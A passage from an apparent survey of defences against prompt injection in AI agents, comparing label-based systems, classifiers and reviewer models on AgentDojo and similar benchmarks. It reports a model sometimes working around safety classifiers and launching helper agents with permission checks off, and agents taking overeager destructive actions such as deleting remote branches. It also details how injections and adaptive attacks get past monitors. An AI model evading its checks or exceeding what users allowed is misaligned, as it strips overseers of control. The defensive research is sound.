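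In their tests, Costa and colleagues let the agent send an email that met either rule. They also loosened the rule on trust, so that it checked whether the choice of tool was trusted but ignored the labels of the arguments. The agent could therefore send the manager a summary that a quarantined model had written from untrusted emails. They applied the same loosened rule to payments, so the payment tool could receive an account number that the quarantined model had taken from an untrusted bill.

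They also tightened the rule on readers to block any message containing an untrusted link, since links can leak data.

### A meeting request, step by step

Variables work well when the agent can choose its actions without knowing what the data says. Costa and colleagues also consider a request for which it can't. A user asks the assistant to read the latest three emails, check whether any of them asks for a meeting, and create a calendar entry if so. FIDES can handle it as follows:

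1. The privileged model calls the mail tool. The emails are untrusted, so the software stores them in a variable.
2. The privileged model asks a quarantined model whether the variable contains a meeting request. Constrained decoding forces the answer to be true or false, and the software stores it in a second variable.
3. The privileged model opens the second variable and learns one bit of information, the answer to a yes-or-no question.
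4. If the answer is yes, it asks the quarantined model to extract the date, time and participants in the format that the calendar tool expects. These go into a third variable.
5. It calls the calendar tool with the third variable, without seeing what is in it.

Strictly, the software should refuse the last step, because the context now contains an untrusted answer. To permit it, FIDES adds the type of the data to the label and ranks types by how much information they can carry:

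true or false ⊑ a choice from a fixed list ⊑ free text

A yes-or-no answer carries one bit, and a choice from a list of n items carries at most log₂ n bits, which is three bits for eight items. Free text has no such limit, so it can hold an instruction or a stolen password. A policy can therefore allow an action based on an untrusted yes or no but block one based on untrusted text.

A hostile email can still make the quarantined model answer yes when there is no request, and it supplies the details in the third variable, so the user may find a false meeting in the calendar. It can't make the assistant forward the mailbox, because none of the possible answers leads to that action. But each further question lets the attacker control another bit, so an agent that asks many questions loses some of this protection.

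### What enforcement cost on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o and compared it with a basic planner, an ordinary agent loop in which one model reads every result. The attacker knew which tools the agent had and added instructions to the data telling the agent to use them.

A manual check of the results found 152 successful injections against the basic planner with no policies, 21 against FIDES with its policies switched off, and none against either agent with policies enforced. So the variables alone stopped most of the attacks, and the policies stopped the rest. The 21 succeeded because the privileged model can open any variable and, with the policies off, nothing stops it from acting on what it reads.

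Under AgentDojo's own scoring, three attacks still succeeded against FIDES with policies. Costa and colleagues discounted these and similar cases for the other agents. In some cases, the agent tried to call a tool but the policy blocked it. In others, the policy allowed the action, or the injection only changed some wording.

Their labelling also favoured the defence, because they marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. A developer doesn't know in advance where attacks will appear and may label fields wrongly, so the zero shows only that the rules work when the labels are right.

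The table gives the share of tasks each agent completed when not under attack. The last row gives the share of tasks that Costa and colleagues classed as data-independent, meaning that the same sequence of tool calls would solve the task whatever the data contains.

| | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic planner, no policies, GPT-4o | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
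| Basic planner with policies, GPT-4o | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with policies, GPT-4o | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |
| FIDES with policies, o1 | 64.5% | 68.0% | 56.2% | 54.3% |
| Data-independent tasks | 95.0% | 90.0% | 56.2% | 57.1% |

With GPT-4o, FIDES completed on average about 8 percentage points more tasks than the basic planner under the same policies, but 34 points fewer than the unprotected agent. It did worse than the basic planner only on travel tasks. The policies allow many travel tools to run in an untrusted context as long as no private data gets out, so the basic planner lost nothing there, while GPT-4o often mishandled FIDES's variables.

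OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, used the variables better, and the lead over the basic planner with policies grew to 16 points. FIDES should in principle be able to complete every data-independent task under these policies, so the last row suggests where a better model could still help. In banking and Slack, o1 reached or came close to the share in that row, although some of its successes may be lucky guesses on other tasks. Many of the remaining banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policies are meant to prevent. In workspace and travel, a better model could still improve the results considerably.

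Costa and colleagues left constrained decoding out of this test because they thought most AgentDojo tasks didn't need it. The test therefore didn't measure how well the yes-or-no method from the meeting example works, or how many more data-dependent tasks it would let the agent complete.

Kolluri and colleagues later ran FIDES on two newer reasoning models, o3-mini and o4-mini. They chose these because reasoning models handle variables and labels better, even though GPT-4o completes more tasks without them.

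Other policies may let agents complete more tasks. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) applied FIDES's policy to AgentDojo's standard GPT-4o agent, which completed 33.2% of the tasks without attacks. The same agent completed 62.5% under the paper's own policy, which uses more detailed records of where data came from. But *SPA* (2026), a proposal for agents that keep their state between requests, points out that someone has to write such a detailed policy for each tool. The guarantee then depends on every one of those policies being correct and complete, rather than on a single rule that covers the whole system.

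An agent can also try to recover after a refusal. FIDES reports the violation to the model, which may find another way to finish the task. *APPA* (2026) automates this by searching through changes that the policy permits.

### Where labels fall short

In May 2026 Microsoft released FIDES as part of Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) contrasts FIDES with the two defences it describes as most common, a warning in the developer's instructions and a homemade allowlist. Developers who adopt FIDES must decide what to label as trusted and who may read it.

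Labels can be too strict or too generous. Costa and colleagues infer an email's readers from its sender and recipients, but someone may since have forwarded it to the whole company, in which case the label is too strict and blocks harmless messages. A label that is too generous causes more harm, because every later check relies on it. Costa and colleagues consider letting a system mark a document as trusted after a classifier finds no injection in it, but warn that this could weaken the guarantee, since a classifier can be wrong.

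Even when the labels are correct, an injection can still change a message's content, as it can with a fixed plan. One of AgentDojo's travel attacks is meant only to make the agent recommend a particular hotel, and the policies don't prevent that. The recommendation keeps its untrusted label, though, so the application could show the user a warning or withhold the text.

The agent can also make a bad decision using only trusted data. In one banking task, the user asked it to change the password if there had been a suspicious transaction. The amounts and dates were trusted, but the description of the transaction was hidden in a variable. GPT-4o decided from the large amount alone that the transaction was suspicious and changed the password. The policy allowed this because nothing untrusted had influenced the choice.

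Information can also leak through the agent's choice of actions. Suppose an assistant accepts a public invitation only if its user's confidential calendar is free. The acceptance contains no text from the calendar, but it tells the organiser something about it. FIDES doesn't prevent this. It guarantees a weaker property called explicit secrecy:

if d₁ =ₗ d₂, then g(d₁) =ₗ g(d₂)

Here d₁ and d₂ are two versions of the tools' data that may contain different secrets but look the same to an outsider (written d₁ =ₗ d₂). The function g is the effect of a particular sequence of tool calls. The rule requires that if the agent makes the same calls on both versions, the results also look the same to an outsider. It doesn't cover cases where a secret leads the agent to make different calls.

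A stronger property, noninterference, does cover it. Costa and colleagues considered noninterference too restrictive because, in their design, it would more or less stop the agent from changing anything public once it had read anything secret.

### A stricter guarantee

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) argue in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* that agents can have the stronger guarantee and still be useful. They begin with two leaks in CaMeL, the system in which a privileged model writes a program that processes labelled data.

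Information can leak through code that doesn't run. Suppose a program changes a public value only if an account balance is low. Whether or not the value changes, it reveals whether the balance is low. CaMeL marks the value as secret only if it changes, so an unchanged value keeps its public label. Security researchers have known about this problem since the 1970s.

The other comes from retries. When a policy blocks CaMeL's program, ordinary code outside the label tracking has the model try again. The policy's decision can depend on a secret, so each attempt may reveal one bit of it. Most such systems tolerate a one-bit leak, but repeated retries can reveal the whole secret.

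LLMbda is a small programming language for writing agents. Every value carries a label, as does the conversation with the model. A program can copy a conversation, use the copy to read an untrusted document, and then discard it, so a developer can build the dual model pattern without a fixed architecture. If a secret determines whether a program adds to a public conversation, the software blocks the addition. This closes the first leak, because the program can no longer add to the conversation in one case and not in the other.

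The guarantee has to allow for a model that gives different answers to the same question. Take two runs that differ only in their secrets, and let μ and ν be the probabilities of each outcome that an outsider might see. Garby and colleagues prove that some third set of probabilities ω, with a total of at most 1, is at least as large as both everywhere:

μ(x) ≤ ω(x) and ν(x) ≤ ω(x) for every outcome x

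If both runs always finish, μ and ν each add up to 1. They must then both equal ω, so the outsider sees exactly the same probabilities and learns nothing. If some runs don't finish, for example because a policy stops them, the totals fall short of 1 and leave room for a difference. That difference is at most the average chance of not finishing:

Δ(μ, ν) ≤ (div(μ) + div(ν)) / 2

Here Δ is the distance between the two sets of probabilities, and div is the chance that a run doesn't finish. If one run in ten doesn't finish, the distance is at most 0.1. Garby and colleagues checked the proof by computer. The proof covers the same program that calls the model, so there is no separate implementation that could differ from it.

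No useful agent can keep untrusted data out of every decision, so LLMbda has a command, `endorse`, that relabels a value as trusted. FIDES makes a similar exception for short answers through its policies, but LLMbda's exception appears in the program, where a reviewer can find it. A second theorem shows that endorsing data can't expose secrets, whatever untrusted input the attacker supplies.

They then built an agent called Randori in the language and tested it on AgentDojo's banking tasks. To avoid the leak through retries, Randori writes a program and corrects it using made-up data, and touches the real account only when the program works. Three models each faced 144 combinations of task and attack three times, for a total of 1,296 runs. Two attacks succeeded, both against GPT-5.2 and on the same combination. The user had asked the agent to read a file and pay as it instructed, and the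 attacker had replaced the file's contents. The altered file would carry the same labels as a real bill.

In 97 of the 144 combinations, the attack needed a tool that a plan for the user's task would never include, so separating the models would generally have stopped it without labels. Only the other 47 combinations tested the label checks.

Using Randori reduced usefulness only slightly. With no attacks, Randori completed 75% of the tasks on GPT-5.2, while CaMeL completed 66.7% with its policies off and 37.5% with them on. But there were only 16 tasks, so the margins of error are around 20 percentage points or more. The systems were also restricted differently, since Randori used only some of CaMeL's policies and its model could endorse untrusted data. When Garby and colleagues removed that ability, the completion rate fell from 75% to 62.5% on Qwen3.7-plus and from 64.6% to 54.2% on MiMo-v2.5.

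The language does not prevent a model from endorsing too much, although the model must decide what to endorse before it reads any untrusted data. The proof assumes that every data source is part of the program. This was true of Randori's bank, which was a simulation written in LLMbda, but the proof would not cover a real bank.

### Tracing influence after the fact

FIDES treats everything in the context as having affected the output, so it blocks some harmless actions. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, a system that tries to identify what actually affected the output. After a run ends, NeuroTaint searches the log, including any notes the agent saved and later read back, for an untrusted source that could have contributed to each sensitive action.

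NeuroTaint looks for signs that untrusted text influenced an agent's action, starting with those that are easiest to check. Where it can, it adds a unique marker to the text and checks whether the marker appears in the action. It then looks for shared wording, and after that for similar meaning, first across the whole source and then in short passages, since a hostile sentence may be a tiny part of a long web page. The source may have affected the agent's choice even if nothing matches, so NeuroTaint then replaces the source with neutral text and asks a language model whether the agent would still have taken the action.

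Cai and colleagues built a benchmark of 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks. In half of them, untrusted data reached or influenced a sensitive action. They scored each system by F1 (maximum 1), which combines the share of its alarms that were right with the share of real cases it found. NeuroTaint scored 0.928, with 16 false alarms and 13 missed cases, while FIDES scored 0.522, with 106 false alarms and 92 missed cases.

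That comparison puts FIDES at a disadvantage. FIDES is designed to refuse actions that might be unsafe, and it refuses some safe ones to be certain of stopping the unsafe ones. The comparison counted each unnecessary refusal as an error. The benchmark also concentrates on the kinds of influence that NeuroTaint was built to find. The two systems scored almost the same on two older benchmarks, InjecAgent and ToolEmu, which only measure whether the agent behaved unsafely.

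Most of these tests used GPT-4.1-mini. When Claude Opus 4.6 ran the agent instead, NeuroTaint's score fell to 0.678 and FIDES's to 0.343. Cai and colleagues suggest that stronger models refuse some attacks before taking any sensitive action, so the log contains less to detect.

NeuroTaint's errors came mostly from text that the agent had reworded several times, and from outputs that resembled an untrusted source but came from the model's general knowledge. Its judgements are estimates, so it can't provide the kind of guarantee that FIDES does. It also runs too late to stop the action it examines. It is better suited to working out afterwards which email led to a bad payment.

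A correct answer to that question doesn't settle whether the payment was justified. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to record what agents do, distinguishes the information that influenced an action from the evidence that supports it. For example, a false note in an agent's memory can cause an action without justifying it.

### Leaks without an injection

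All of these systems concentrate on hostile text that changes what the agent does for its user. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) studies outsiders who get private information from an agent by sending it requests that look ordinary. In its main example, an agent holds a man's mental health diagnosis, and his former wife wants to know it.

Researchers tested agents whose instructions told them to get consent before answering a request for information. This protection depended on the model recognising such a request, which it often failed to do when an outsider presented the disclosure as work on a shared document. In a second attack, the agent tidied a list of true and false records, and the ones it kept showed which were true. In a third, the request and the disclosure went through different channels, so the agent didn't connect them. Against one elaborate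 set of instructions, the three attacks extracted 52.2%, 75.6% and 43.8% of the private items, respectively.

FlowSeal, the paper's defence, uses ordinary code instead of the agent's model to decide when an output needs checking. Each private record has a label naming its owner, and the code tracks which records the agent has read. When the agent tries to write or send anything, the code checks the destination. If the recipient is unknown and the agent has read private records, a separate model compares those records with the proposed output and returns "safe" or "blocked". This second model doesn't receive the conversation, so the outsider can't reframe its task. Leakage in the three attacks fell to 0.5%, 2.3% and 2.2%.

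The fixed rules decide when to check, but a model still has to judge whether the text leaks anything. Shim and colleagues measured how much depends on that judgement by replacing it with fixed answers in the shared-document attack. When the code blocked every doubtful message, 1.3% of the items leaked, but the agent completed none of its legitimate tasks. When the code allowed them all, the agent completed 79.4% of the tasks and leaked 24.9% of the items. When the model decided, the agent completed 72.4% of the tasks.

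Those legitimate tasks didn't involve private data. In a separate test where the owner was willing to consent to a disclosure, FlowSeal shared only 32.7% of the records it should have, while the other defences shared 61.0% to 85.6%. FlowSeal also asked for consent less often than they did.

In the FIDES design that Costa and colleagues describe, ordinary code checks the labels before each call. That doesn't match the account by Shim and colleagues, who write that FIDES would be open to their attacks because the language model enforces all its policies. FIDES's rule on readers could block a diagnosis from reaching a shared page, if the record had the right label and the developer applied the rule strictly. The tidied list is a harder case, because the agent writes nothing private but reveals the secret through what it deletes. Explicit secrecy doesn't cover such leaks. Shim and colleagues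 didn't test FIDES, so how it would do against any of the three attacks is still unknown.

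## How well do classifiers and checking models catch bad inputs and outputs?

Like FlowSeal, many defences rely on a trained model to judge free text, and these models make mistakes. Some defences use a classifier, a model that sorts text into categories such as "injection" and "harmless". Others ask a general-purpose language model to judge the text against a list of criteria.

### Where a check can sit

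A developer can use a classifier or checking model to screen text entering the agent's context, tool calls the agent proposes, or output leaving the system.

A check on incoming text examines an email or web page before the agent reads it, so it can stop an attack at the start. But it can't take into account what the agent does later, and legitimate documents often contain instructions. A filter strict enough to catch most attacks may therefore also remove text that the agent needs. In *AttriGuard*, He, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran several published filters on AgentDojo with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent's model. One filter, PIGuard, cut the average attack success rate from 16.89% to 0.85%, but it also cut the share of tasks the agent completed when not under attack from 57.61% to 34.78%.

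A check on tool calls examines the agent's action, so it can ignore hostile text that had no effect on the agent. The developer has to decide whether the check should also read tool results. Reading them may expose it to the same email that deceived the agent, but without them it has no record of where the agent got a value. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives the example of an agent acting on a job number that the user never mentioned. Without the tool results, the check can't distinguish a number the agent looked up from one it made up. This kind of check also misses attacks that need no tool call, such as one that falsifies a summary.

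An output check examines a reply or message just before the agent sends it. It can catch accidental leaks, and it can compare the text with the private records that the agent has read, as FlowSeal did. But it can't undo earlier tool calls, and the text alone doesn't show whether the owner of the data agreed to share it. It also misses information the agent reveals through its choice of actions.

EchoLeak, a 2025 flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, let an attack past checks on both input and output. According to Aim Security, the company that found it, Copilot had a classifier that checked incoming text for injections, a filter that removed outside links from replies, and a browser rule that limited which sites could supply images. The classifier let the attacker's email through. The link filter didn't cover every way of writing a link, and the browser rule allowed a Microsoft service that could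 pass data on to other sites. Microsoft has since fixed the flaw.

### AttriGuard: testing what caused a tool call

He and colleagues think that filters on incoming text fail because attackers can always reword an injection. Whatever its wording, an injection has to make the agent do something that the user's request wouldn't have led to. AttriGuard therefore tests whether the agent would still make a call if outside text could inform it but not direct it:

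1. The agent reads the full tool results and proposes a call as usual.
2. A model rewrites the tool results to keep the facts but weaken anything that might steer the agent. It turns structured data into plain sentences and commands into third-person reports. For example, an order to send a report becomes a note that the text calls for one to be sent.
3. The software runs the agent's model again at the same step, with the same record of past actions but with the rewritten results.
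4. If the second run proposes the same tool with the same arguments, the call goes ahead. If only the arguments differ, another model judges whether the call fits the user's request. If the second run doesn't propose that tool, the software blocks the call and tells the agent to return to the user's task.

Suppose the office assistant has read the email with the instruction to forward the top message in the mailbox. In the second run, that email contains only a report that somebody wants a message forwarded. The user asked for a summary of Project X, so the assistant should have no reason to forward anything, and the software would block the call.

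He and colleagues define the quantity they are trying to estimate as the control effect of outside text on a call c:

CE(c) = log p(c) − log p₀(c)

Here p(c) is the probability that the agent proposes the call after reading the real tool results, and p₀(c) is the probability if those results could supply facts but not steer the agent. A large difference means outside text caused the call. Commercial models usually don't provide these probabilities, so AttriGuard uses one extra run as a rough substitute.

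Giving the agent only the rewritten text would take less computation, but rewriting loses details the agent needs. When He and colleagues tried this with GPT-4.1-mini, the agent completed 61.76% of its tasks, compared with 70.59% under the full method. Flattening only the structured data let 12.17% of attacks succeed, and rewriting the commands as well stopped all of them.

The main tests used four models and four styles of handwritten attack on AgentDojo, plus a sample of 400 attacks from ASB, the benchmark that Wen and colleagues also used. He and colleagues report that no attack succeeded against AttriGuard. The table gives their AgentDojo results for Gemini 2.5 Flash, with times measured during one of the four styles of attack.

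| Defence | Utility without attacks | Average attack success rate | Seconds per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.61% | 16.89% | 11.48 |
| PromptArmor | 54.35% | 0.54% | 21.05 |
| MELON | 54.35% | 0.26% | 16.55 |
| CaMeL | 38.04% | 0% | 165.47 |
| AttriGuard | 67.39% | 0% | 32.40 |

AttriGuard took about three times as long as the undefended agent but only a fifth as long as CaMeL. Utility rose, which is surprising for a defence that mainly blocks calls. The rise may come partly from an added instruction that tells the agent to make independent calls together. With Llama 3.3 70B, however, utility fell from 59.78% to 54.35%, and the agent used about twice as many tokens. That model did worst on the travel tasks, which can need up to 18 tool calls. Its choices varied more from run to run, so AttriGuard blocked some legitimate calls.

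The zero also depends on which attacks count, because He and colleagues removed 62 of the 944 attack cases. In those cases, either the attack only changed the agent's wording or the user had told the agent to do whatever a file said. They don't try to defend against either kind of attack, so the altered bill that fooled Randori would fall outside AttriGuard's protection.

### AgentVisor: a reviewer between the agent and its tools

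Models often recognise an injection when asked about it directly, yet follow the same injection in the middle of a task. *AgentVisor* (Ying, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a separate model for checking. The design follows that of virtual machines, in which a trusted layer controls what an untrusted operating system can do to the hardware.

The reviewing model, or Visor, receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and a short record of earlier tool calls. It doesn't receive the emails or web pages that the agent has read. It checks each proposed call in this order:

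1. Suitability: do the developer's instructions allow this assistant to use this tool?
2. Taint: does the call serve a goal that follows from the user's request?
3. Integrity: do the arguments match the people, files and limits that the user specified?

AgentVisor's taint check relies on a model to judge whether a goal fits the task. "Taint" normally refers to tracking untrusted data, as FIDES does with labels, but AgentVisor keeps no labels.

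If a call fails a check, the Visor sends the agent a notice giving the rule the call broke, the reason, and the part of the task the agent may still carry out. The agent rewrites the call once, and the software runs the new version without checking it again. When Ying and colleagues allowed two or three rounds of correction, the attack success rate for injections in outside data stayed at 1.73%, but each task took up to 1.9 times as long as with one round.

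While under attack from injected data, the agent completed 13.33% of its tasks when the Visor only blocked bad calls, and 66.67% when the Visor also gave the notice.

The main tests used GPT-4o as the agent and Gemini 2.5 Flash as the Visor. In 4,900 cases, the user's own message contained the attack. Between 83% and 97% of these attacks succeeded without a defence, depending on their style, and none succeeded with AgentVisor. The cases with injections in outside data came from AgentDojo. The most effective style of attack in these cases succeeded 45.14% of the time without a defence and 0.69% with AgentVisor. The other six styles were a poor test, because none succeeded more than 3.57% of the time even against the undefended agent.

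Without attacks, utility stayed at 85% on AgentDojo and fell from 94.25% to 91.35% on the other benchmark. Tasks took about 1.4 times as long without attacks and 1.7 to 2.3 times as long during them.

Keeping the Visor away from raw documents removes the most direct way to deceive it. However, like AgentSys's validator, the Visor still reads the arguments of earlier calls, which a deceived agent may have written. It also reads short summaries of tool results. Ying and colleagues tried handwritten attacks on the Visor, and none succeeded. They left out attacks that software refines over many attempts, because these need more computing and often don't carry over from one setting to another.

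### Overeager actions in Claude Code

Anthropic uses an input check and a tool-call check in Claude Code, its coding agent. The agent originally asked users for approval before running commands or changing files, but they approved 93% of the requests, and Anthropic concluded that many users had stopped reading them carefully. Claude Code's auto mode replaces most of these requests with checks by trained models.

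A probe scans tool results for injections and, if it finds something suspicious, adds a warning to the agent's context without removing the text. A classifier running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then reviews the agent's more dangerous actions before they happen. The agent can read files, and edit those inside the project, without the classifier's approval. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tool results or the agent's explanations, so hostile text on a web page can't reach it directly, and neither can the agent's justification for an action.

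Anthropic tuned the classifier mainly to catch honest mistakes and overeager actions. An agent is overeager when it tries to do what the user wants but goes further than the user allowed. In one case Anthropic recorded, a user asked the agent to clean up old branches, which are separate lines of work in a code project. The agent issued a command to delete branches on the remote server, although the user may have meant only the local copies. An injection filter would not have caught this, because nobody had planted an instruction.

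The classifier works in two stages. A quick filter first decides whether to block, and errs on the side of blocking. If the filter blocks something, the model reasons through the case and decides again.

| Test | Quick filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real tool calls) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data leaks missed (1,000 artificial cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

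The second stage prevents most of the false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the danger but wrongly decided that the user had agreed to it. For example, a general request to tidy up a code change doesn't give permission to overwrite its history. The 17% figure is also imprecise because it is based on only 52 cases, and the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

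### What these rates mean over thousands of actions

Suppose the classifier reviews 10,000 of an agent's actions, and ten of them are overeager. At Anthropic's rates, it stops about eight of the ten and misses about two. It also blocks 0.4% of the other 9,990, or about 40 harmless actions, so about five in every six blocks are false alarms. The quick filter alone would miss fewer than one overeager action on average, but it would block about 850 harmless ones.

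A false alarm does little harm here, because the agent receives the reason for the block and can try another way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software stops the agent and asks the user.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) reports how well Claude Opus 4.7 resisted injections on a benchmark from Gray Swan, a security company. Attacks succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, and 5% to 6% of the time when the attacker could adapt over 100 attempts. These figures measure how often injections succeed against the model, so they can't be compared with the 17% of overeager actions that the classifier misses.

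If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 0.1%, an attacker who sends 1,000 hostile emails has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. With 10,000 emails, success is almost certain. For 100 attempts the formula gives 9.5%, more than Anthropic measured. Rounding may explain some of the difference. Attacks may also always fail against some targets and succeed repeatedly against others, in which case the attempts aren't independent and the formula overstates the risk.

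### Results for newer models

Anthropic published new tests of the classifier in August 2026, when it made auto mode the default for most Claude Code subscribers. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers each worked through a coding session where a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission request. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, while the classifier blocked 89% of them. Testers became less careful as the session went on, rejecting about 17% of the dangerous commands early on but about 5% after 50 or more requests. They might have taken more care if they had been working on their own projects.

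Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the classifier by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic had never seen some of the attacks in the second test. The miss rates of 7%, 11% and 17% come from different kinds of cases, so they don't show a trend.

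Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test injections, with ten attempts at each of 72 scenarios. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Even if all the attempts were independent, that result would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%, and repeated attempts at the same scenario provide less evidence than attempts at different scenarios. Trajectory Labs had also optimised the attacks against the older Opus 4.7, not the models tested.

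Most of the resistance in that test came from the models themselves. With auto mode off and no other safeguards, only 0.09% of attacks succeeded on average, so there were few for the classifier to stop. The effect of a reviewer is clearer with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, where attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% of the time with OpenAI's own automatic reviewer on. OpenAI released a new version of the reviewer shortly before Anthropic published these results.

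Developers also report progress in system cards, which they publish with new models. Anthropic's June 2026 card for Mythos 5 reports the lowest attack success rate so far on an external injection benchmark from Gray Swan. In September, Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model yet on an external benchmark for injections in outside data.

Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* draws a less favourable conclusion from the June card, namely that Mythos 5 and its safeguards are less effective at blocking injections. The disagreement may come from different tests, since the card also places Mythos 5 between two earlier models on safety tests for coding and computer use.

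A model that resists manipulation by outsiders can still evade a check to finish its task. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of the September card on the forum LessWrong, notes that Mythos 5.1 sometimes worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks. In fewer than 0.01% of cases, it launched helper agents with their permission checks turned off, so the helpers' tool calls could run without reaching a reviewer that might stop them.

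### Attacks that adapt to the defence

Many defences have very low reported attack success rates because their designers tested them on a fixed set of attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), by Milad Nasr and colleagues, tested 12 published defences against attackers who could adapt to each one. The attacks got past all 12, with success rates above 90% for most of them. Most of those defences had near-zero rates in their original tests.

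He and colleagues adapted this method to test AttriGuard and some of the strongest other defences. The attacker knew how the defence worked, could see which calls it blocked, and had 200 attempts at each of 61 AgentDojo cases. These are the results with Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| Defence | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 4.92% | 52.46% |
| PromptArmor | 0% | 29.51% |
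| MELON | 0% | 81.97% |
| AttriGuard | 0% | 6.56% |

PromptArmor uses an ordinary language model to delete injected instructions. It had done better than most of the specially trained classifiers on fixed attacks, perhaps because the training data for such models already included those styles of attack. Its result here shows that its score on fixed attacks was weak evidence of how well it works.

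AttriGuard held up much better. With 500 attempts per case, its attack success rate didn't change, while MELON's rose to 90.16%. Attacks on AttriGuard succeeded in four of the 61 cases on Gemini and six (9.84%) on Llama 3.3, so the exact percentages are uncertain. These tests used a stricter setting than the main ones, which also weakened any claim in the text that one action made another necessary. The same group designed the defence and adapted the attack, so an independent team might find weaknesses that they missed.

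In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) tested automated attacks on agents with no added defence. They used 80 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal from AgentDojo. In the most successful method, a language model wrote the injections and revised them based on the agent's responses. This method succeeded 45.2% of the time against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, but only 4.7% of the time against GPT-5.

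That average doesn't show how many tasks were vulnerable. Hofer and colleagues repeated the search four times, and in 30% of the combinations at least one of the attacks worked on GPT-5. The successful attacks tended to blend in with the surrounding document and present the harmful action as part of the user's task, so filters that look for commands to ignore earlier instructions would probably miss them.

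Reusable injections written by GPT-5-mini succeeded against GPT-5 only 0.4% of the time, compared with 4.7% for those written by GPT-5. A filter's test results may therefore go out of date as attackers get better models.

### Why two checks may miss the same attack

Suppose an input filter and a tool-call check each miss 10% of attacks. If their misses are unrelated, only 1% of attacks get past both. If they miss exactly the same attacks, 10% still get through, as with one check.

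Models with similar training may well make similar mistakes. Hofer and colleagues took injections that had worked on Qwen3-4B and tried them unchanged on other models. One set succeeded 61.3% of the time on Qwen3-4B and 24.7% on the larger Qwen3-32B, but less than 2% on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. These tests attacked agents rather than filters, but they suggest that an injection which fools an agent is more likely to fool a checker from the same family.

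AgentVisor's main test avoided this by using a Gemini model to check an OpenAI model. AttriGuard deliberately runs the same model twice and changes only the text the model reads. Claude Code uses one Claude model to check another, and relies on giving the two models different information.

A checking model from a different family may still make the same mistakes. The injections in the transfer test were mostly strings that mean nothing to a person, and readable text may transfer between models more easily. In He and colleagues' tests, PromptGuard and DataSentinel, two filters from different groups, were both weak against injections that posed as messages from the user. These attacks succeeded 19.84% of the time against PromptGuard and 26.08% against DataSentinel, compared with 32.99% with no defence.

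Sometimes neither check has anything to find. In an exercise at Anthropic, an employee was tricked into pasting a harmful request into Claude Code, so it looked like something the user wanted.

### The case for imperfect filters

Anthropic argues that an imperfect classifier can still be useful, and compares auto mode with what people do without it. As of June 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks turned off. For those users, a classifier that misses 17% of overeager actions is a large improvement. Anthropic concedes that the classifier may be a step backwards for someone who reads every command carefully, and still recommends human review for important changes to live systems.

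Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged for review. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users weren't randomly assigned to the two modes, so differences in their work may explain part of the gap.

Filters can also make attacks harder. An injection aimed at Claude Code has to get past the probe or work despite its warning, and then lead the agent to propose an action that the classifier accepts. An outsider usually doesn't know the user's task and can't see which step failed. The attackers in He and colleagues' adaptive tests had both kinds of information and 200 attempts, so their success rates may overstate what an ordinary attacker could achieve. Repeated failures can alert a person, as when auto mode stops after three blocks in a row.

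The extra effort may not be very great. Hofer and colleagues' search took about 0.6 hours to find an attack on one task and 2.4 hours to find one that could be reused across tasks. If anyone can buy the protected product, an attacker can also practise on their own account, where failed attempts don't alert the victim.

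## How are tools and third-party apps kept apart from one another?

So far, most attacks have arrived in data that a tool fetched, such as an email or a web page. The tool itself can also be hostile or badly written. An agent may use tools from many developers, and the application normally puts all their descriptions and results into one context, where text from one tool can change how the model uses the others.

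### Tools that share a context

In *ISOLATEGPT*, Wu, Roesner and colleagues (2024) examine assistants that run third-party apps. Each app has a plain-language description of what it does, which the model reads, and usually an online service that the assistant can call. To show the risks, the team built VanillaGPT, an ordinary assistant in which all the apps share one context.

In one example, a user has two ride-hailing apps and asks which has the lower fare. One app is malicious and instructs the model to add $10 to the other app's fare, and the model does so.

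Apps that aren't malicious can also interfere with each other. In one test, a travel app requested any personal information that the assistant, VanillaGPT, already had. VanillaGPT sent it details of the user's heart surgery, which the user had given to a medical app. In another test, a fiction-writing app instructed the model to be imaginative and a diagnosis app instructed it to be factual. When the user reported fatigue and pain, the model mixed a story with a diagnosis.

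### The Model Context Protocol

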